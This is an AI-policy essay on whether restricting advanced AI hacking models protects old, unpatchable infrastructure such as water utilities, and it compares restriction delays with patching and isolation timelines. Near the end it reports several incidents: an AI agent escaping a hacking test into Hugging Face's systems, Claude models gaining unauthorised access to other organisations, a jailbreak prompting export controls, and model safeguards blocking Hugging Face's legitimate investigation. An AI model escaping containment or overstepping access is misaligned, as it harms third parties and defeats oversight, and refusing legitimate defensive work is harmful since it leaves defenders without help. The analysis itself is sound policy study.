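In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for AI nonproliferation, a term borrowed from the control of nuclear weapons. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner sets out the usual reasoning before criticising it. On this reasoning, advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a biological weapon. Some people will certainly try, nobody can reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands, so the only option left is to keep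 the models away from them.

Toner says that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, lock down the models' parameters, and build in safeguards that make a model less useful to attackers.

Hendrycks has since applied the worry to old infrastructure. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, quotes him as saying that models like Mythos make it much easier for non-state groups to take down power plants and water systems. Operators often go years without updating these systems, because the parts have to keep working together and one failure can cause others. The infrastructure is "highly vulnerable, and this fact is very difficult to change". If Hendrycks is right, the first premise is true and the third is at least plausible. But Goldstein expects containment to fail, because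 AI companies typically reproduce each other's advances within months.

### Slow organisations as well as old machines

There is strong evidence that important systems will stay unpatched. Dodson and colleagues saw updates on only 0.5% of the Siemens PLCs they followed, and many controllers bought this year will still be running in the late 2030s.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) extend the point from machines to their owners. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

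Their main example is Equifax, a US credit agency. On 6 March 2017, the makers of a web component announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax staff started patching straight away but missed one old application. Intruders got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice until 30 July. They took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory, and the company had spent two years on a modernisation plan without finishing it. Equifax had a patch and far more money than a town water department, but it couldn't change quickly.

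Murphy and Stone argue that most such organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were few, had limited time and sometimes feared arrest. AI can do much of the work, coach beginners and remove clues that investigators use to identify an attacker. Attackers may therefore begin to target organisations that were previously not worth the effort.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn against assuming that attacks will increase in proportion as flaws become cheaper to find. A flaw is worth little to an attacker until someone turns it into an exploit that works reliably against a real target, which is why one buyer reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for working iPhone exploits in 2024. Attackers can also use stolen passwords or flaws that are already public, which is often cheaper than developing a new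 exploit.

The second premise also needs rewording for a controller that obeys any sender, because AI helps an attacker there by explaining which commands would cause damage. This broadens the danger and also makes restriction harder. A company can train its model to refuse to write exploits, but plant engineers need a model that can explain Modbus commands, so a restriction that protected these controllers would also block a good deal of ordinary engineering help.

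### Other protections, and attackers who get stronger

An unpatchable system may have other protection, depending on the system and its owner. Taking a controller off the public internet stops direct attacks from there, whatever AI model the attacker has. An insulin pump that goes home with a patient has no gateway in front of it, so the third premise is close to true for that pump. Most plants fall between these two cases because their barriers stop some intruders.

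Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that experts think familiar security and policy measures can largely control the risks. That view fits most of the 2026 attacks, which relied on old weaknesses. It is less reassuring about later attacks, because a barrier that stops a person may not stop an AI agent that works through the night trying every route.

With its measures in place, the invented water utility had a 3.2% yearly chance of an intruder taking control, or 9.5% if attackers had stronger AI. If restriction kept the stronger AI from attackers for the first five months, the chance over that year would be about 6.9%. Restriction would make the barriers more effective temporarily, which is a better argument for it than the claim that barriers don't work.

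### Why restriction only delays

The fourth premise is the weakest. Toner explains why by distinguishing between the best model at any time and a fixed level of skill. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching a level that somebody has already reached falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a powerful home computer only a couple of years later. An attacker who wants to damage a power grid needs a certain level of skill, not the best model.

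Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could watch a few large facilities at first, but would eventually have to watch anybody with a large plot of land. Controls on a fixed level of AI skill would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling the spread of advanced AI gets harder as more companies develop it.

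In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that society should build resilience to misuse. After Project Glasswing began, they estimated in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To make that gap much longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. They also call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could suddenly end the protection, and the damage would be worse if everyone had relied on it.

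Some of the capability is already publicly available. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* describes an experiment in which a mid-range open-weight model, run inside a program that coordinated several AI agents, found ten unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Google confirmed all ten. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* mentions that Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos' findings with models that Anthropic already sold to anyone. These results suggest that the lag between models can overstate the time defenders have, although finding flaws in a browser falls far short of damaging a power plant.

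Toner still sees value in delay. She calls the time between a skill's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", and would use it to help infrastructure operators improve their security, build better defensive tools and plan for recovery. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, as well as better forecasts, which would let preparations start earlier without restricting anything. She disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about permanent control, but they could all support holding back a model for six months.

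### What owners can finish in the time

The table compares the delay with how long different protections take. The four- and seven-month delays are the ends of the range AISI measured in July for how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills. Delays of 12 and 24 months would need much tighter control than anyone has achieved.

| Task | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
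| Take 12 known pumping stations off the internet (5 days) | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Carry out the small utility's whole plan with one part-time engineer (12 months) | Unfinished | Unfinished | Finished | Finished |
| Carry out the same plan with a full-time engineer (2 months) | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Write a fix and install it on office computers (133 days) | Just missed | Finished | Finished | Finished |
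| Write a fix and install it at a yearly shutdown | 8% of plants | 33% of plants | 75% of plants | All plants |
| Remove unsupported edge devices at the pace of BOD 26-02 (18 months) | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished | Finished |
| Replace equipment that lasts 20 years | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The times for the utility come from the invented example. The 133 days are the usual 90-day disclosure deadline plus the median installation time of 43 days. Because 43 days is a median, many offices would take longer. The shutdown figures assume that the maker also needs 90 days, that plants spread their shutdowns evenly over the year, and that testing takes no time.

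No realistic restriction would last long enough for operators to replace their unpatchable equipment. Even two years would be enough to replace only a tenth of the equipment that has a 20-year life. Operators could easily disconnect known devices during the shortest restriction. The utility's plan needs only 40 days of work, so hiring a full-time engineer for two months would help the utility more than extending a restriction from four months to seven.

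A whole sector would move more slowly than one utility, because somebody has to find each exposed device and persuade its owner to act. Nobody seems to have measured how long this takes, so the next table uses assumed rates.

| Remaining exposed devices that owners take offline each month | Offline after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 46% |
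| 20% | 59% | 79% | 93% |

Past behaviour suggests that the top row is the more realistic one, because most of the devices Dodson and colleagues followed stayed at the same internet address for years. At the rate in that row, a seven-month delay achieves very little. If owners disconnected 20% of the devices a month, most would be offline before attackers caught up.

Restricting one model after another doesn't add these delays together. If open models stay five months behind, attackers in December 2028 will have roughly the skills that the leading companies' models had in July 2028, however many models the companies have restricted by then. Owners get five extra months to prepare for each level of skill. But a controller that an owner disconnected in 2026 will still be offline in 2028, so an early start helps against later models too.

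### When a short delay prevents great harm

Restricting a model for even a few months can matter a great deal when a patchable product protects equipment that nobody can patch. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in a gateway that thousands of utilities use, and the maker needs 30 days to write a fix. Attackers who had the same model from the start could find the flaw while every gateway was still vulnerable. If they got the model four months later, owners would have had about 90 days to install the fix. In the Qualys records, 21% of instances of a flaw were still unfixed about 90 days after CISA listed it.

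In this example, the delay would protect nearly four-fifths of the gateways, and the old controllers behind them, from that flaw. The real share might be lower because the Qualys figures cover only flaws already under attack. An attacker with a weaker model could also study the published fix, as happened in the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that defenders may have needed only a few weeks for software such as Mozilla's. They contrast this with biological threats, where vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare. Old industrial equipment is closer to the biological case because replacing it takes years, although owners can isolate it much sooner.

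### Attackers whom restriction does not stop

States with their own hacking programmes have little need for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that the countries with the largest electronic spying agencies have probably had similar capabilities for years, and that Mythos mainly makes the work cheaper by replacing people with machines. A large state can afford to hire people to prepare an attack on a power grid.

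Restriction is more likely to affect smaller states and criminal groups. Just Security warns that Mythos could let many more governments and criminal groups carry out operations that used to require experts, but adds that restricting its release "only buys time". The 2026 attacks on US water utilities suggest that some saboteurs don't need the ability to carry out such operations.

Restricting customers' access to a model also doesn't prevent accidents inside the AI company, which still has to contain the model during testing. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking skills and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Aspen Digital. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

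### Necessary, sufficient or worth the cost

People often run together three claims about restriction:

- **It is necessary:** these systems can't be made acceptably safe without it.
- **It is sufficient:** they will be acceptably safe if it is in place.
- **It is worth its cost:** it prevents more harm than it causes.

The claim that restriction is unavoidable is false for a controller on the public internet, because the owner can disconnect it. The claim is more plausible for a device that nobody can isolate, such as the insulin pump, but no known restriction lasts as long as the pump. A seven-month delay can't protect an owner who needs protection for ten years. Restriction is also insufficient, because it doesn't stop large states, people using open models or anyone with a stolen password.

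Restriction can be worth its cost even if owners of unpatchable systems do nothing with the extra time. Suppose attackers with stronger AI would cause an extra $100 million of damage a month, and restriction stops 60% of it while it lasts. Suppose restriction also costs $30 million a month, mostly because defenders without access find and fix fewer problems. The net benefit is then $30 million a month. If states and users of open models cause most of the damage, so that restriction stops only 20% of it, the same policy has a net cost of $10 million a month.

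These figures are invented, and rare disasters could easily outweigh them. A 1% monthly chance of a $10 billion attack adds $100 million a month to the expected damage. Two people who agree about how long restrictions last and how slowly plants patch can therefore still disagree about restriction because one worries more about a catastrophe.

How much a restriction harms defenders depends heavily on the kind of restriction. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's refusals. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the controls covered all foreign nationals, and complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely. Defenders also lost access for 18 days, until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

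Narrower restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack. Pesoli and colleagues argue against this kind of dependence on a small number of AI companies.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three signs that a government measure is extraordinary and so needs a stronger justification: it acts on expected rather than proven harm, it burdens people who did not cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The June controls show at least the first two signs. A company that vets users of its own model for a few months also acts on expected harm, but it doesn't give the government new powers, and it can stop when the reason for vetting has gone. The facts about unpatchable systems support that kind of temporary restriction much better than they support a permanent licensing system.

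### Spending on isolation and replacement instead

The facts that support restriction also support a different policy. If equipment lasts 20 years and rarely gets patches, governments could pay to isolate it now and to replace the most dangerous devices sooner. Isolation also works against large states and attackers who don't use AI, and it still works after an open model matches the restricted ones. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who find flaws in those systems.

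Other proposals aim to give defenders the best tools first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recommends extending initiatives like Project Glasswing to operational technology. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for open-source tools, money and technical help for municipal water systems and electric utilities. Aspen Digital proposes that CISA publish a catalogue of useful models with worked examples, but warns that handing out models without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal".

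A model that finds more flaws is of limited use to the owner of equipment that will never get a fix. The owner would gain more from a model that maps the network and finds forgotten connections, such as one between the office and the pumps. Murphy and Stone think AI could have found the application Equifax missed by mapping its network in this way.

If 1,000 similar utilities followed the small utility's plan, the equipment and outside services would cost roughly $56 million, and the work would take roughly 40,000 person-days. At 20 working days a month, that is about 290 engineers for seven months, or 500 for four. The money is modest for a national government, but it would be hard to find that many people who understand both networks and pumps.

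Waiting could make the shortage worse. Murphy and Stone point out that organisations usually increase security spending after an attack. If AI leads to attacks on many of them at once, they will all try to hire the same few specialists. Among other measures, Murphy and Stone recommend that governments pay for security audits at small organisations and make companies liable when careless security exposes customers' data, but they don't propose restricting AI models.

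### Operators who will not manage in time

The strongest objection to the case for spending is that the weakest operators won't isolate or replace their equipment before attackers get the models. Toner concedes that it may be extremely difficult to change how infrastructure providers handle security, and that attacks could then cause huge damage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their approach needs many organisations to act together, which the US government has not been good at arranging. Restriction needs less coordination, because the decision rests with a few companies or one government.

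CISA, the agency best placed to help US operators, has also become weaker. Axios reported in April that the Trump administration had cut the agency's funding and staff and proposed more cuts, and that the administration's nominee to run it had been waiting for Senate confirmation for more than a year.

This is a good reason to keep the temporary restrictions while help reaches these operators, but not to rely on restriction. A utility that can't act within seven months may not act within 24 either. If nobody sends an engineer, the town will still have the same pump connected to the internet when the delay ends.

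Help would reach the weakest operators faster if it didn't depend on each of them to start the work. Many exposed controllers are online through mobile networks, so mobile carriers could block industrial commands from the public internet by default and let owners who need outside access ask for an exception. A few carriers could protect many devices this way, including those whose owners have never read a security notice. Some owners would temporarily lose contact with a remote pump, so the carriers would have to warn them first, give them time to respond, and have a quick way to restore the connection if a block caused trouble.
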